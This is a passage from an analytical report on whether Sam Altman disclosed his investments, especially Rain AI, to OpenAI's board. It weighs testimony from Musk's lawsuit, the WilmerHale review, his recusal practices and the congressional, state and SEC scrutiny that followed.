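This makes it less likely that the directors of 2023 knew about Rain, but it doesn't show what the board heard in 2019. Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, and he could have told the board about Rain when OpenAI signed the letter without disclosing the rest. The Journal's sources are also unnamed, and directors who dismissed a popular chief executive had an interest in justifying the decision.

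Some former directors have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, said the decision had no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted what he called misunderstandings.

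Toner joined the board in 2021, so she couldn't say from her own knowledge what it heard in 2019. Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were directors that year and all testified, so they were the obvious people to ask about Rain. The Associated Press and Reuters do not mention the company in their reports of the trial.

Toner's most specific accusation about money concerns a different investment, OpenAI's start-up fund. On a podcast in 2024, Quartz reported, she said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund while claiming to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". OpenAI has described his ownership as a temporary legal arrangement. If Toner is right, Altman failed to tell directors about an interest much more closely tied to OpenAI than Rain was. That makes it easier to believe that he didn't mention Rain either,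 though it isn't direct evidence.

### OpenAI's review and its new safeguards

The board that took over when Altman returned promised an independent review of the events. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

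According to the summary, the old board did not dismiss Altman because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was moving too fast. Nor was it worried about the company's finances or about what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners. Altman's personal investments are not among the causes it rules out. The summary is therefore consistent with the Journal's account but does not confirm it, since a board could lose trust in a chief executive partly because it didn't know what he owned. OpenAI has not published the full findings.

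In the same statement, OpenAI said it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy, but did not say how. It also announced new board committees but named only one, on mission and strategy. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told the Journal later in 2024 that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed all potential conflicts involving directors and officers. Neither the policy nor the committee's decisions are public.

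These safeguards came five years after the letter, so they did not apply to it. They were in place by October 2025, when OpenAI bought Rain's patents, but OpenAI has not said whether the audit committee reviewed that purchase.

Taylor also said that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". Taylor joined the board in November 2023 and was well placed to judge this from then on, but for 2019 he would have had to rely on old records or other people's memories.

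### The trial exhibit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused its leaders of enriching themselves from a charity. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. On 12 May 2026 his lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026).

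The fusion company Helion accounted for $1.7 billion of this, the payments company Stripe for $633 million and Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, for $258 million. The other six companies were Reddit, the chipmaker Cerebras, Degree (which makes the management software Lattice), the device maker Humane, Software Applications and the drug developer Trialspark.

Rain is not among the nine, and any explanation is guesswork. The compilers may not have counted a letter that never led to a purchase as business, though they listed Helion, from which OpenAI had never bought any power. Perhaps Rain was missing because Altman's stake was worthless by the end of 2025, but that would not fully explain it, since the list included Reddit, whose shares Altman had already sold, and Humane, which had sold most of its assets to HP and stopped selling its only product.

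The patent sale should have counted as business, and it took place before the end of 2025. But the press did not report it until August 2026, three months after the trial. The simplest guess is that Musk's lawyers had not heard of it and saw little use in raising the letter when they had Helion to talk about. Rain's absence is therefore weak evidence that its dealings with OpenAI were harmless.

Altman made his broadest statement about disclosure under cross-examination. According to a Bay City News report in The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he had recused himself as appropriate. Taken literally, this covers Rain and is the closest thing to sworn evidence that the board knew about that conflict. But the report paraphrases his answer, and he was responding to a general attack on OpenAI's dealings with companies he had invested in. He may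 have been thinking of the nine companies on the list, or of the policy in force since 2024.

Molo tried to show that Altman's statements about his interests could be true but incomplete. He cited Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest through another company.

### How Altman's recusals worked

Asked what recusal meant in the case of Helion, Altman said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. Under this narrow definition, an executive can propose, recommend and argue for a deal, as long as other people make the final decision.

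That is roughly what happened with Helion, of which Altman owns about a third. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for the idea. He then took no part in the 2024 agreement on behalf of either company and did not sign it. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026, while spending what he called "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. OpenAI's directors almost certainly knew about his interest in Helion. It is less clear how much his recommendation influenced people who worked for him.

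Altman later suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure, according to a Journal account reported by Business Today. On paper, the value of his Helion stake would have risen from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. He was formally recused, but some employees avoided the internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest, so Altman evidently could not force the deal through.

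OpenAI instead signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has since mentioned this agreement to prospective investors, much as Rain did with its letter from OpenAI.

Altman went further with Reddit, taking part in negotiations for the 2024 deal that gave OpenAI access to Reddit's content for $200 million. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context, that other people were in the room, and that the board was to approve the final terms. He also said the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action.

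These safeguards are reasonable if the board knew the size of his stake, which had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit listed its shares two months earlier. Reddit's share price rose 13 per cent on news of the deal, which would have added about $80 million to the value of a holding that size.

Cerebras is the critics' weakest example, although its business is the closest to Rain's. It has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025. He had little to gain compared with his other holdings, and OpenAI obviously needs computing power.

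Recusal at OpenAI also does not limit what Altman asks of other people. The Journal reported that he had asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. A very similar claim is that he pitched Rain to OpenAI's investors in November 2024. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but their similarity makes each somewhat more believable.

If Altman followed the same practice in 2019, he could have pressed for the Rain letter while leaving the approval to a colleague, who may not have been independent of him. Brockman, for example, has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund, according to a House Oversight Committee letter (2026). It is not publicly known whether Brockman was involved in the Rain letter.

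### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk said he would appeal.

The court dismissed Musk's case because of the time limit, and the verdict settled nothing about Altman's conflicts of interest, including whether he had disclosed them properly. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Altman's investments came up mainly as evidence of his motives and honesty. OpenAI's win therefore doesn't prove that its safeguards worked.

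### Congress, the states and the SEC

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in start-ups "are used to artificially inflate valuations" of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders have a stake. OpenAI's letter of intent to Rain raised a similar concern, but Comer's main example was Helion and he did not mention Rain.

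Comer asked for a briefing on the audit committee, all documents about it, and every conflict of interest policy OpenAI had used since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. The policies would show what rules applied to Altman in 2019, but not whether he followed them. To determine that, Comer's committee would need Altman's disclosures or the board's minutes from that year, and Comer did not specifically request either. No reply from OpenAI or finding by Comer's committee has become widely known.

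Comer's letter also overstates the evidence about 2023 by presenting the directors' ignorance of Altman's investments as the reason they removed him. Business Today's summary of the same Journal report describes that ignorance as a source of unease and a concern of some who voted against him. Toner's testimony that there was no single cause fits the summary better than the letter.

Ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 12 May, accusing Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public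 Offering* (2026) reported their argument that state pension funds would probably have to buy the shares through pooled investments. That is a sound reason to demand disclosure, but the letter requested scrutiny and did not result from an investigation. The SEC declined to comment.

The following month, 42 attorneys general opened their own inquiry into OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that it concerns user safety, data practices and child protection. It is unrelated to Altman's investments.

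OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft share-offering document to the SEC in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Companies can keep such drafts private until shortly before they start marketing the shares. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to put safety first, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI has therefore not had to publish the document.

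A public version might say little about Rain anyway. SEC rules generally require a company going public to disclose related-party transactions from about the last three financial years, so the 2019 letter would almost certainly be too old. The patent purchase is recent enough, but the price or Altman's interest in the sale may have been too small to report.

### What the critics and defenders rely on

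The best-known collection of complaints is *The OpenAI Files*, which two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said in its press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing". The groups drew on more than 200 sources, including legal complaints, social media posts and news reports. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of the material was already public. The collection is useful because it puts the accusations in one place, but when it repeats a news story, it adds no evidence for it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

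The critics' case for a pattern is strongest on Helion and the start-up fund. Altman has confirmed the main facts about Helion under oath, and the sums are large enough to influence anyone's judgement. With the fund, a former director has said publicly that the board did not know. Rain is an early example of a deal that could have benefited Altman, but no witness has said that he hid it from the board.

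Altman and Taylor have defended Altman's conduct in general terms. Neither is on record saying that the board knew about Rain in 2019, which would be the simplest answer to the criticism. They may simply not have been asked publicly. The letter was a small matter for OpenAI by 2026, and the people involved may not remember it well.

The Information offered the best defence of Altman that draws on Rain itself, using the company to show that his backing does not guarantee much help from OpenAI. What happened to Rain is good evidence against favouritism, at least in the later years. It is much weaker evidence about disclosure, because Altman had to tell the board about his stake before anyone knew how the deal would turn out.
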